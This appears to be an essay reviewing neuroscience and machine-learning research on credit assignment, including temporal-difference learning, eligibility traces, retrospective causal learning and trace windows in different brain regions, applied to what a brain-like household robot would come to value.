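Byrnes builds his Thought Assessors on the same principle. He starts with a short-term predictor, a circuit that learns to predict a signal a fraction of a second ahead, say 0.3 seconds. He then connects its output to the steering subsystem. Most of the time the steering subsystem has no better information, so it sends the prediction back as the correct answer. When something definite happens, such as food arriving in the mouth, it sends its own signal instead. Between these overrides, each new prediction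 serves as the correct answer for the one made 0.3 seconds earlier. This turns the circuit into a long-term predictor that can anticipate events minutes away.

He describes two versions. In the "summation" version, the steering subsystem adds each reward to the current guess, and the value function learns to predict the sum of all future rewards. This is textbook TD learning. In the "switch" version, the override replaces the guess, and the value function learns to predict the next override, whenever it comes. The two versions give the same values if there is only one reward, as in the water example or in the Go program AlphaGo, which got its only reward at the end of each game. They differ when rewards continue. If the robot got a reward of 1 every second for three seconds, the thought just before the first reward would be worth 3 in the summation version and 1 in the switch version.

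Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to a switch. When he stubs his toe, the pain sometimes lasts 20 seconds and sometimes 40, and the longer pain doesn't seem twice as bad to him. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a result that supports summation instead. In a task with several steps, the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys closely matched the difference between the sum of several future rewards and the prediction of that sum. Byrnes expects neither version to be exactly right, and he doesn't think the choice matters much to his larger picture. It could matter to designers, because a summation robot would have more reason than a switch robot to make the rewarded state last.

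If value could move back only 0.3 seconds at a time, learning would often be impractically slow. Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold and going upstairs for a sweater, which takes 30 seconds, or 100 steps of 0.3 seconds. If each step were a separate thought, the first thought would need 199 trips to get halfway to its final value at a learning rate of 0.5. But he keeps the idea of putting on the sweater in mind the whole way up, so it is still active when he gets warm and can gain value in a single step. A concept that the robot kept in mind from the handover until the reward could also gain value in a single step.

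In his longer example, he first tried prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, two years ago, and it was much better than his Thought Assessors had predicted. The steering subsystem sent a correction, and his concept of himself eating the cake gained value. He has wanted another slice ever since, enough to drop hints before his birthday.

The bite gave value to eating, and he has to explain how that value reached the planning. He orders thoughts about the cake from least to most "real": an idle thought about cake, a possible plan to get some, a decision to do it, and the fork on its way to his mouth. For almost everything a person wants, each kind of thought often comes just before the next. He thinks the value function learns this general pattern very early in life. When something new turns out to be good, all the thoughts leading up to it gain value together, with the idle ones gaining least.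 Each step from musing towards action then feels like a small improvement, so the more practical thought tends to replace the vaguer one and stay.

Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of this step. A reader objected that a vivid daydream about eating the cake must activate the concept far more strongly than looking up a cash machine on the way to buying eggs, yet the second thought is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that people can tell a workable plan from a fantasy, so the cortex must contain signals that distinguish them, and the value function will learn to use those signals. Fantasies keep a little value because they sometimes turn into plans. The reply is plausible, but it relies on signals that nobody has identified.

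If he is right, a plan could become attractive to a robot before the robot had tried it. Once the thought "she has what she needs" had value, wondering whether she was thirsty would gain some too, and a plan to check on her would gain more. Similarly, a robot that valued the thought of the tone would come to find some appeal in wondering where the sound came from, and more in a plan to reach the loudspeaker.

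## The view that credit goes to what the learner infers caused the reward

The recency account and the temporal-difference account both assign credit based on timing. Some learning is hard to explain with either. In experiments by Revusky and Garcia, rats tasted something new and, hours later, received radiation that made them sick. They avoided the taste after that single episode. An ordinary eligibility trace that lost 1% of its strength each second would be practically zero after half an hour, and value can't pass back along a chain of events that happens only once. Byrnes explains such cases by proposing that tastes leave a longer-lasting trace.

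The rats may instead have looked back for a likely cause of their sickness. If so, closeness in time is only a clue, and a learner can disregard it when better clues are available.

### Contingency

In the late 1960s the psychologist Robert Rescorla repeatedly played rats a two-minute noise and gave them electric shocks at random moments. One group got shocks only during the noise. Another got shocks at that same rate during both the noise and the silence between noises. Both groups experienced noise and shock together equally often, but only the first came to fear the noise.

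What differed was the contingency, which is how much more likely an outcome is with an event than without it:

contingency = chance of reward with the event − chance of reward without it

If a child gets a sweet on 75% of the days she tidies her room and never on other days, the contingency is 0.75. If her father also starts giving her a sweet on half of the other days, the contingency drops to 0.25, although she still gets a sweet on 75% of the days she tidies.

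A simple error-correcting learner can reproduce Rescorla's result if the cage also counts as a cue. Shocks during the silence make the cage frightening, so a shock during the noise is less surprising, and the small error teaches the learner little about the noise. Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed this explanation in 1972. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, objects that they had to divide the silence into imaginary two-minute trials and count each one without a shock as a failure. Nothing in the cage marks these trials. As they get shorter, the number of failures grows without limit and the predicted fear approaches zero. He concludes that animals must keep track of rates, the number of events divided by the time elapsed. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* adds that models of the Rescorla–Wagner type predict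 only a hidden strength of association and don't specify how it turns into behaviour.

### Delay compared with the usual wait

Suppose a rat has been in a chamber for six hours when a noise comes on, and one second later it gets its first shock. Few people would call that a coincidence. John Gibbon, Peter Balsam and Randy Gallistel propose that animals judge such cases by a ratio, the informativeness of the cue:

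informativeness = usual time between rewards ÷ time from cue to reward

Punishments work the same way. Here the ratio is 21,600, and Gallistel puts the odds against a coincidence at 370 to 1 after a single shock. If shocks came every two seconds, the ratio would be only 2. This would also explain the sick rats, since a few hours is short compared with the months they had lived without nausea.

If only the ratio matters, multiplying both intervals by ten should change nothing. Gibbon and colleagues tested this with 41 groups of pigeons, varying the delay between a light and food from 1 to 64 seconds and the gap between trials from 6 to 768 seconds. Longer delays slowed learning, and longer gaps sped it up. When both increased in proportion, the birds needed the same number of trials to learn. Over most of the range, doubling the ratio of gap to delay halved the number of rewards they needed.

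The evidence from rats and mice was less consistent, and some experiments found no effect of the ratio. Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, therefore trained 14 groups of rats with ratios from 1.5 to 300. The rats learned in fewer trials as the ratio rose, but doubling a high ratio cut the number of trials by only about a third. After long training, how often a rat responded to the cue depended on the delay, not the ratio. Relative timing may therefore determine how soon an animal learns a connection, while the absolute delay still affects how often it responds.

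Gallistel and Timothy Shahan tested whether rats could learn to press a lever for food that came long after the press. They kept the rats in the chamber for a long time before the lever first appeared. A press then brought food after 2 minutes in one experiment and 16 minutes in another. Each rat had a partner that got food at the same times, regardless of what the partner did. In most pairs, after one reward, the rat whose press had earned the food pressed more than its partner. Gallistel concludes that decaying eligibility traces do not exist. The experiments show that traces lasting a few seconds cannot be the whole explanation, but they don't rule out traces altogether, because an animal could have them and also be able to look back further.

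Knowledge about timing helps people too. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites an experiment in which cues to how the trials were structured made people much better at judging causes despite a delay.

The household robot's designers would benefit from relative timing if they kept rewards rare. If the robot hands over a glass of water once an hour, the thought "she has what she needs", which comes two seconds before the reward, has an informativeness of 1,800 (the time between rewards divided by the delay). "She looks pleased" comes one second before, so its informativeness is 3,600. Gallistel measures the strength of an association by the logarithm of this ratio, which gives 10.8 and 11.8 bits, almost the same. With a handover every ten seconds, the figures would be 2.3 and 3.3 bits. A TD learner would apply the same discount for a two-second delay on either schedule. Even with rare rewards,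 though, the tone would gain the strongest association, because it arrives with the reward.

### Looking back from a reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) turned the idea of looking back from a reward into an algorithm. An animal meets far more sights and sounds than rewards, so checking what came before each reward is easier than predicting what follows every sight and sound.

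Suppose a dog hears a bag rustle 100 times in a month and gets 10 treats, each just after a rustle. Looking forward from a rustle, the chance of a treat is only 10%. Looking back from a treat, the chance that a rustle came before it is 100%. The learner stores this backward figure and compares it with how often a rustle would have come before a treat by chance. When it needs a forecast, it converts one figure into the other with Bayes' rule:

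chance of reward after cue = chance of cue before reward × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues)

For the dog this gives 1 × 10/100, or 10%.

In this model, which Jeong and colleagues call ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its cause, rather than signaling a prediction error. A reward is important in this way from the start, and a cue becomes so once the animal has learned that it leads to reward.

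The team devised eleven tests for which this model and TD learning predict different results. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, in mice. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. TD learning predicts the largest response to the earliest drops, because they are the least expected. But the dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

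Jeong and colleagues also tested whether value passes back along a chain. When one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar, TD learning predicted that the dopamine response to the second cue would develop first. Instead, the two responses rose together and separated only later. The researchers then suppressed dopamine neurons between the second cue and the reward, which should have stopped a TD learner from learning the task, but every mouse learned it. In another test, they lengthened the delay between a cue and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. If the longer delay discounted the reward, the dopamine response to the cue should have shrunk. It didn't, although the mice soon licked later. They also found no dopamine peak moving gradually backwards in time, which conflicts with the recordings by Amo and colleagues.

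Jeong and colleagues say that all eleven results favoured their model. But a TD learner's predictions depend on how it divides its experience into situations, and they acknowledge that they could rule out only the usual ways of dividing it. They also assumed that the animal already knows how far back to look for causes.

### The reply from TD learning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, studied how mice divide up their experience. They trained mice with an odour that led to water 75% of the time. Then, on trials that had been blank, they gave one group extra water without warning and another group extra water after a new odour. In both groups, the contingency between the original odour and water dropped from 0.75 to 0.25.

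Only the mice that got the extra water without warning licked less after the original odour, and their dopamine response to it also dropped much further than the other group's. Neither contingency alone nor the retrospective model can explain this difference, because the original odour now came before the same share of the rewards in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried some 21,000 settings of the retrospective model, and none explained the difference.

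A TD learner could do this if it represented the wait between trials, which earlier versions did not. The TD error at an odour is the value just after it minus the value just before. When free water may arrive at any moment, waiting already has some value, so the odour raises value by less. When a new odour signals all the extra water, waiting has less value, because water never arrives without an odour first. A neural network that learned only from TD errors developed a similar representation of the wait without being given one. Qian and colleagues argue that TD learning already performs part of causal inference, because subtracting the value just before a cue is a way of estimating what would have happened without it.

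A commentary, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the results as reaffirming the TD account. But *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* had earlier reported that when rats got one of two foods for free, a model based on causal relationships matched their dopamine signals better than a standard reinforcement learning model. Qian and colleagues say their TD models can reproduce those data too.

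Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, reply that mice treat two odours leading to the same water as partly interchangeable. Every cued drop of water then still follows "an odour that means water", which protects what the mice learned about the original odour. With this assumption, the retrospective model also fits the data. Both sides have now made their models fit by changing their assumptions about how mice represent the task, so a good fit to these data is weak evidence for either model.

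The new experiments in the same paper are harder for TD learning to explain. Mice learned that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half the time. The researchers then played tone A without sugar until the mice stopped licking. This usually doesn't erase what an animal has learned, and when A led to sugar again, these mice relearned it within a few trials. Another group had the same sessions with A, then separate sessions with only tone B, which still led to sugar half the time. These mice relearned A much more slowly, as if they had lost the original memory. A learner that changes a cue's value only when the cue is present would not have changed A's value during the sessions with B, whereas one that checks at each reward whether A came first would have learned that it usually didn't.

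When tones A and B were mixed in the same sessions, the memory of A also faded, unless the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived. If a robot learned like this, rewarding it in the same way for mopping an empty kitchen would weaken the link between reward and "she has what she needs", even though it wasn't thinking about her at the time.

### Why rare rewards teach more

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, published in February 2026 by Dennis Burke, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues, tests the retrospective account in another way. Mice heard a short tone and got sugar water just over a second later. They began licking in anticipation after an average of 94 trials when trials were about a minute apart, and after 8.8 when trials were ten minutes apart. The total training time was about the same, so the mice learned as much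 from six pairings in an hour as from fifty. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials with the shorter interval and 3.6 with the longer one.

The same rule held for gaps between trials of 30 seconds to ten minutes, but not for gaps of an hour, when the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. Neither having only six trials a day nor spending more time in the chamber without rewards explained the faster learning. Extra tones that led to nothing barely affected it.

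A retrospective learner would behave this way because it updates its record of what comes before rewards only when a reward arrives, but updates the overall rates of cues and rewards all the time. To combine the two with Bayes' rule, it has to average both over the same stretch of the past, so if rewards are ten times rarer, each one has to count ten times as much. A TD learner can come close to the results if its learning rate rises in the same proportion, but TD learning doesn't require this.

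Gallistel cites an earlier report of the results from the one-minute and ten-minute groups as support for his rule. The rules give different predictions when only some tones lead to sugar. Gallistel's ratio implies that mice should then need the same number of rewards as before. When half the tones led to sugar, they needed only 45 rewards, about half as many as before. This is what one would expect if the time between rewards sets the rate of learning.

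### Monkeys and people who credit the wrong choice

In most of these experiments the animals only had to anticipate a reward. Experiments that let them choose between several options can show which choice gets the credit when a reward earned by one arrives near others. Mark Walton and colleagues (2010) let macaques choose repeatedly among three pictures whose chances of reward kept changing. Healthy monkeys credited each reward to the choice that had earned it. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, could no longer do this. They still learned, but from a rough average of recent choices and rewards. If such a monkey had chosen one picture many times, then switched to another and got a reward, some of the credit went to the old picture.

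The damage seems to have removed a system that credits the true cause of a reward and left one that spreads credit to other events that happened close to the reward. Gerhard Jocham and colleagues (2016) found signs of both systems in healthy people. Their volunteers learned mostly from rewards their choices had caused, but also somewhat from rewards that merely came at about the same time. Brain scans linked the precise learning to the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and the less precise kinds to the amygdala and to circuits that connect the cortex with the striatum.

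These experiments measure choices, so they are better evidence about the actor than about the critic. But the volunteers knew how the task worked and stray rewards still swayed them a little, so it is risky to assume that understanding the cause of a reward stops credit by recency. A robot with both systems could understand that it earned its reward by helping and still come to like the tone.

### A crude rule that learning improves

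Shard theory, proposed by the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, offers one way to combine the two kinds of credit. A small child who gets juice after grabbing a pouch becomes more likely to grab the next one. Over time she builds up many such tendencies, called shards, each of which makes her more likely to choose the kinds of plans that previously led to reward. Since genes can't pick out the neurons that will represent juice, they can supply only a crude rule for assigning credit. People learn to assign it more accurately, as when an adult who feels ill after dinner suspects the oysters rather than the song that was playing.

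The crude rule might be to credit whichever computations differ from those of a moment ago. When the child tastes a sweet, the taste is new and gets the credit, while a radio that has been on all morning gets none. Under the simple recency rule, the radio would have gained a little. But the change-based rule also ignores anything the learner keeps steadily in mind. Byrnes holds the idea of putting on a sweater all the way upstairs, so that idea would gain nothing when he gets warm. If the robot was still thinking about the person when the reward came, its concept of her would gain nothing either, and the credit would go to the tone because only the tone was new.

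Critics object that this rule leaves out top-down influence, the effect of existing expectations and goals on how a brain handles new input. A cook waiting for the oven timer responds to its beep differently from a guest who isn't. If expectations help determine which computations change, even the crude rule depends on what a person has already learned and may be less simple than it looks.

### Hindsight in machines

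Computer scientists have also built programs that look back. In hindsight credit assignment, a program learns to infer from an outcome what it probably did earlier. Suppose it takes an umbrella on half of all mornings, but on 90% of the days when it gets a reward for staying dry. Taking the umbrella then gets 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, times the reward as credit, and leaving it at home gets 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, times the reward. If the umbrella had made no difference, both figures would be 1 and the two actions would get equal credit. The credit doesn't have to shrink as the delay between action and reward grows.

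Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, tested a version of this problem with fifty steps, in which only the first choice matters. A good choice earns 0.02 at the end and a bad one costs 0.02. Every step before the last brings either 0.12 or −0.08 at random, which easily hides the useful signal. An existing method, COCOA, applies hindsight to later rewards but credits each immediate reward to the action just taken. It learned slowly even with perfect hindsight. The paper's new method applies hindsight to immediate rewards as well and learned much faster.

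A drawback of using hindsight is that the program has to learn what its past actions probably were, and this knowledge goes out of date as its behaviour changes. Ramesh and colleagues found that standard actor–critic methods are still preferable when informative feedback closely follows an action. Their method also gives credit to actions, so it trains the actor but does not determine which of the three concepts the robot would value.

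### What the robot would infer

On every ordinary handover, all three of the robot's thoughts come before the reward or with it. A learner that only counts what precedes rewards would have no basis for favoring "she has what she needs" over "she looks pleased", or the reverse. On the retrospective account, the two thoughts would start to gain value together, whereas in a TD learner without traces the intended concept lags behind. Their values would diverge later, once the robot had learned that she looks pleased because she has what she needs.

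Unusual episodes would affect the two kinds of learner differently. If a joke gets a smile but no reward, a TD learner lowers the value of smiles. A retrospective learner expects less reward after smiles for a while but keeps its record that smiles come before rewards, so the old preference can return quickly. If the robot instead brings a medicine she dislikes and gets a reward while she frowns, the simple TD learner doesn't change the value of smiles, because none occurred. The retrospective learner records a reward without a smile, which permanently weakens the link between smiles and rewards.

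Neither episode is evidence that the tone isn't the cause, since it still sounds with every reward. A robot that understood causes might conclude that the tone only accompanies the reward, much as people know that a barometer doesn't cause storms. But it might also work out, correctly, that a sensor detects the handover and sends the reward, and the sensor is a more direct cause than the person's relief. Her relief, her smile and the sensor's signal may all be causes of the same reward, so a robot can be right about why it was rewarded and still value something its designers did not intend.

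## How long after a thought a reward can still reach it

The three accounts of credit assignment make different predictions once there is a delay between a thought and its reward. If credit depends on recency alone, a reward can reinforce a thought only while that thought's eligibility trace lasts. A temporal-difference learner can use shorter traces, because each one has to last only until the next thought, and repetition passes value back to earlier thoughts. A learner that infers causes may have no fixed limit. As evidence for this, some of Gallistel and Shahan's rats learned to press a lever for food that came 16 minutes later.

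Learning despite a long delay is therefore weak evidence by itself, because what the animal saw, heard and did while it waited also matters.

### What fills the gap

Some early experiments seemed to show that delaying a reward did not harm learning. In the 1940s, the Yale psychologist C. Theodore Perin pointed to two of them. Watson's rats dug through sawdust to reach food, and they learned just as easily when they had to wait 30 seconds to eat it as when they ate at once. Warden and Haas found that even a five-minute wait did not slow rats down in learning a maze. But other experiments had found large effects of delay.

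In both experiments, the rats spent the delay in the place where they were about to eat. Rats soon come to value a place where they eat, so digging or running the maze immediately brought them something they valued, even though the food came later.

Suppose a rat's traces last one second and food comes ten seconds after it presses a lever. If nothing happens in between, the trace of the press is gone by the time the food arrives. Now suppose the press turns on a light that stays on until the food comes. The light gains value because it is on when the rat eats. From then on, each press immediately produces something valuable, and the press gains value too. An experimenter who looked only at the ten-second delay would conclude that the rat's traces lasted at least ten seconds.

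Psychologists traditionally explained learning over delays in this way, according to Barnes's thesis on the subject. They assumed that an animal could associate two events only if they were close together, and that a chain of events in between provided this closeness. Temporal-difference learning formalizes much the same idea.

In 1948 the psychologist G. R. Grice tried to remove any cues that could link a rat's choice to a delayed reward. His rats chose between a white alley and a black one, and only one colour led to food. The colours kept switching sides, so position gave no clue, and after choosing, every rat waited in the same grey compartment. With no delay, the rats learned quickly. With a delay of five seconds they needed hundreds of trials, and with ten seconds most had still not learned after more than a thousand. They did much better when Grice put a cue back, for example by making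 the food box the same colour as the alley. If traces alone had linked the choice to the reward, the cue should have made little difference.

Food comes with other cues, such as the click of the feeder and the walk to the dish. In 1985 Black, Belluzzi and Stein avoided most of these by rewarding rats with electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which rats will work hard to get. The stimulation came 1, 2, 3 or 6 seconds after the rat pressed a bar, and pressing again during the delay restarted it. Control rats received stimulation immediately but had to space their presses by the same interval, so that both groups had equal opportunities for reward. The rats with delayed stimulation pressed significantly less than the controls at every delay, even one second.

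This might mean that the window is shorter than a second, or that delayed stimulation is a weaker reward. When the experimenters swapped the two schedules, the rats' rate of pressing quickly changed to match, which suggests a weaker reward. *The cost of delaying rewarding brain stimulation* reports that six rats that already knew how to press a lever needed stimulation at a frequency about 10% higher for each second of delay, up to 2.2 seconds. That loss seems too small to explain how badly a one-second delay affected rats that were still learning, but the two experiments used different measures and are hard to compare.

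Lattal and Gleeson (1990) got a very different result with hungry rats and pigeons that had never been in an experiment. Nobody taught the animals to press the lever or peck the key, and no light or sound marked the delay. They still learned to respond when the reward came up to 30 seconds later, although they responded slowly.

The animals' own position and behavior may have helped them learn despite the delay. A rat that has just pressed a lever may still be standing beside it when the food arrives. Grice's rats had no such help. If extra presses don't restart the delay, a rat can also press again shortly before the food arrives. Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, therefore measured the delays that rats actually experienced. They gave rats two levers, one of which delivered food after 0,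 10 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. All the groups learned to prefer that lever, but the longer the delay, the less they pressed it. The time from the last press to the food could be much shorter than the delay the experimenters had set.

Cardinal and Cheung also destroyed the core of the nucleus accumbens in some of their rats. With no delay, these rats pressed more than healthy ones. With a delay of 10 or 20 seconds, they pressed less, and the difference remained after allowing for the delays they had experienced. So this region seems to help rats learn when a reward is delayed, but isn't necessary when it is immediate.

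Damage to the hippocampus had the opposite effect. According to *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, a delay impaired learning less in rats with such damage than in healthy rats. This is possibly because healthy rats credit some of the reward to the cage, which is present throughout the delay, whereas rats with a damaged hippocampus are less aware of their surroundings. If so, whatever fills the delay can reduce the credit an act receives as well as help credit reach it.

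### Seconds or steps

People can learn from a single reward about choices they made several steps earlier. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (Lehmann, Xu and colleagues, 2019), volunteers made a series of choices before they reached a rewarded goal. After one success, a temporal-difference learner without traces would learn to repeat only the last choice. The volunteers tended to repeat their earlier choices too, and changes in their pupil size also fitted a model with traces. But people can remember what they did and work out that it helped, so a fading trace is not the only possible explanation.

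It isn't clear that such a mark fades with time. Tartaglia, Clarke and Herzog (2017), in *What to Choose Next?*, found that in people it faded with the number of decisions made since, regardless of how much time had passed. Pausing for ten seconds between two choices would then lose no more credit than pausing for one second.

Cues between an action and its outcome affect learning in people too. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, the outcome came 2 or 6 seconds after an action, and in some conditions a half-second signal appeared 1.5 seconds after the action. Whether the signal interfered with learning or helped it depended on the delay between the action and its outcome.

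### How long a synapse stays ready

Neuroscientists can avoid most of these difficulties by looking for the trace itself. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) describes the rule that many neuroscientists have in mind. When one neuron sends a signal to another and the second neuron is also active, the synapse (the connection between them) enters a temporary state called a flag. The synapse changes strength only if a third factor, such as a burst of dopamine, arrives before the flag fades. Dopamine reaches many synapses at once, but only the flagged ones change.

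The textbook trace requires only an active input. This rule also requires the receiving neuron to be active, so a thought could be active and still leave no flag at some of its synapses.

In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014), Sho Yagishita and colleagues measured how long after a synapse is active dopamine can still strengthen it. In slices of mouse brain, they used light to release dopamine and glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger, separately. They then watched the dendritic spines, tiny bumps on the receiving neuron that swell as a synapse gets stronger. Dopamine made the spines swell only if it came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate. The limit seems to come from an enzyme that rapidly breaks down cAMP, a molecule that has to build up inside the neuron before the spine can grow.

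Shindou and colleagues (2019) found an even narrower window in the mouse striatum. Dopamine strengthened synapses that had been active two seconds earlier, but had no such effect at shorter or longer delays. The researchers called the trace left by this activity silent because the synapse showed no strengthening until the dopamine came.

In the textbook formula, by contrast, a trace is strongest at the moment of activity and then fades, so in the household robot the tone gets the most credit because it sounds as the reward arrives. A trace that peaks later would change the order. With Yagishita's window, the pleased look, one second before the reward, would be well placed to get credit, and the tone might come too late to get any. With Shindou's window, the credit would go to the thought "she has what she needs", only because it comes two seconds before the reward.

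Experiments on live animals support a short window but give less support to the idea that it opens late. In *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens* (2022), Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues played mice a half-second tone and put a drop of sweetened water directly to their mouths, so the mice received it at a precisely known time. Each mouse had 180 pairings in about an hour. The mice learned to lick at the tone when the water came at its start, half a second later or one second later. They did not learn when the water came two seconds later or before the tone.

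The signal from the tone might have taken time to reach the nucleus accumbens, so the team also replaced the tone with weak stimulation of the fibres that run there from the amygdala, and found the same window. Mice that failed to learn with the stimulation at two seconds succeeded the next day at one second, so the stimulation was working. In the experiments with the tone, a drug that blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens prevented learning, as did a peptide that blocked CaMKII, an enzyme involved in strengthening synapses.

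Amo and colleagues' mice did learn about an odour that began three seconds before water, but they had far more practice. Temporal-difference learning can account for both results, since value can spread further back from the reward over many sessions. Yamaguchi and colleagues mention another possibility, that traces build up when several events follow one another.

*Sensory Reinforced Corticostriatal Plasticity* describes a similar limit in the pathway from the motor cortex to the striatum. A flash of light strengthened the striatum's response to electrical stimulation of the cortex if the flash followed the stimulation after a suitable delay. A flash that came before the stimulation, or too long after it, had no effect.

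The hippocampus follows a different rule. In 2017 Bittner and colleagues reported that a single long surge of voltage inside a hippocampal neuron can strengthen inputs that were active within a few seconds before it or, to a lesser extent, after it. Later recordings from running mice, in *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, showed that silent neurons began to respond to a particular place within a single lap. The mouse reached that place shortly before the point where the surge had occurred, and the distance between the two depended on the mouse's speed, as one would expect if the window were a stretch of time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, found that this kind of learning was severely impaired in mice with a mutation that shortens CaMKII signalling.

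These surges don't have to signal reward, so the hippocampal experiments may reveal more about how a world model links one moment to the next than about how its concepts gain value. But dopamine can act late in the hippocampus too. *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine* (Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen, 2015) found that dopamine strengthened a synapse when it arrived after a pattern of activity that would normally weaken that synapse. *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces* (Hong, Mesik and colleagues, 2022) describes traces in the visual cortex that two other messengers act on, with norepinephrine turning them into a stronger response and serotonin into a weaker one.

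### Poison, hours later

None of these windows is long enough to explain how Revusky and Garcia's rats learned to avoid a taste that came hours before they fell ill.

In 1966 Garcia and Koelling gave rats a taste, a flash and a click every time they licked a spout. Some of the rats then became ill, and others got electric shocks. Later, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste but not the flash and click, while the shocked rats did the opposite. Both groups had experienced all three cues together, so timing cannot explain why they learned to avoid different ones.

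Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, measured how long after tasting something rats can still learn to associate it with nausea. Rats drank saccharin-flavoured water for the first time, and 1 to 20 hours later they got an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They learned to avoid saccharin at every delay up to 8 hours, but not at 20. Delays of up to 3 hours produced a strong aversion, which took about seven days of testing to wear off. After delays of 4 to 8 hours, the aversion was weaker and wore off in about four days. When the nausea came before the taste, the rats didn't learn to avoid saccharin.

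The 20-hour result is hard to explain if only relative timing matters. If the rats were about two months old and had never been ill, they had lived roughly 70 times as long as the delay. By Gallistel's measure that is a strong connection, but the rats didn't learn it.

Adaikkan and Rosenblum also looked for a physical mark in the insular cortex, which processes taste. Within half an hour of the new taste, the enzyme CaMKII in that region had switched to a self-sustaining active form. It was still in that form at 3 hours but not at 5, which matches the period of strong learning. Blocking the enzyme with a drug 25 minutes after the drink weakened the aversion, even when the nausea came 5 hours after the taste.

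But CaMKII may only set up the mark. Blocking it 2 hours after the drink, an hour before the nausea, had a small and statistically insignificant effect. Blocking AMPA receptors, which receive glutamate signals, at that point did weaken the aversion, so these receptors may maintain the mark. None of the drugs erased the aversion completely, and none had any effect 4 hours after the drink. Adaikkan and Rosenblum conclude that the weaker trace depends on something else, possibly in other parts of the brain.

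Newer recordings suggest another way to bridge the gap. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and made them ill half an hour later. Mice that had never tasted it developed a strong aversion, while those that had drunk it on each of the four previous days still preferred it to water.

The team recorded from the central amygdala throughout. The new flavour activated 34% of neurons there, compared with 11% for water. Most of this activity died down after the mice stopped drinking, so the neurons weren't just staying active until the illness. But when the researchers stimulated the brainstem neurons that signal illness, the neurons for the new flavour became active again, while those for water hardly responded. The flavour neurons that this signal excited most responded more strongly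 when the mice tasted the flavour again days later.

In a sense, this means Byrnes's original rule that credit goes to whatever is active right now still holds, because the illness reactivates the neurons that represent the old flavour. But something has to determine which neurons the illness can reactivate, and Zimmerman and colleagues propose that another enzyme, PKA, does this as a "biochemical eligibility trace". New flavours raised PKA activity in the amygdala, while familiar ones barely did. The rise they measured lasted only tens of seconds, but they presume that its later effects on the neurons last much longer. They also don't know how well the illness signal would single out one of several recent flavours.

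### One window for each circuit

Byrnes explains taste aversion with his two additions to the recency rule: a Thought Assessor can credit only the concepts that reach it, and neurons in the taste cortex stay flagged for hours after they fire. On this view, evolution set the length of the window and the kinds of concept eligible for credit together, to suit what each circuit has to predict. A circuit that predicts nausea needs a window of hours because bad food takes that long to cause it, whereas a predator's footsteps come only seconds before the attack.

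The measured windows vary widely between brain regions. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work that found synaptic traces lasting about 5 seconds in the neocortex and 10 minutes in the hippocampus.

| Where | How long after the activity learning was still possible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens | 1 second, but not 2 | mice learning about a tone, in Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| Striatum | 0.3 to 2 seconds | brain slices, in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* |
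| Neocortex | about 5 seconds | work cited by Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| Hippocampus | about 10 minutes | work cited by Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| Taste cortex and connected areas | 3 hours strongly, 8 hours weakly | rats learning about nausea, in Adaikkan and Rosenblum |

Some details of Byrnes's version need correcting. He says the aversion attaches to tastes from a few hours earlier, not a few seconds earlier, but Zimmerman's mice learned with a half-hour delay, and Adaikkan and Rosenblum's rats learned very well with a one-hour delay, the shortest they tried. The flag he cites in the taste cortex accounts for only about the first 3 of the 8 hours. Eligibility depends on more than the kind of input, since a familiar flavour arrives by the same route as a new one but becomes much less aversive.

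Garcia and Koelling's results also fit the view that animals infer causes, if rats start life expecting food to cause sickness and sudden pain to come from something they can see or hear. The two explanations may be similar, because a circuit that connects nausea only to tastes, and keeps those tastes available for a few hours, in effect builds in the expectation that recent food causes sickness.

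### What a designer may infer

Evolution has varied trace length from about a second to several hours, so the brain has no standard figure for the programmers of a brain-like AI to copy. They could choose the length themselves, and if their sensor always took two seconds to respond, they could also make the trace peak after that delay.

They would also have to decide whether to count in seconds or steps. If the robot had ten thoughts a second instead of one, twenty steps would separate "she has what she needs" from the reward. A trace that halved at each step would have shrunk to about a millionth of its original size by then.

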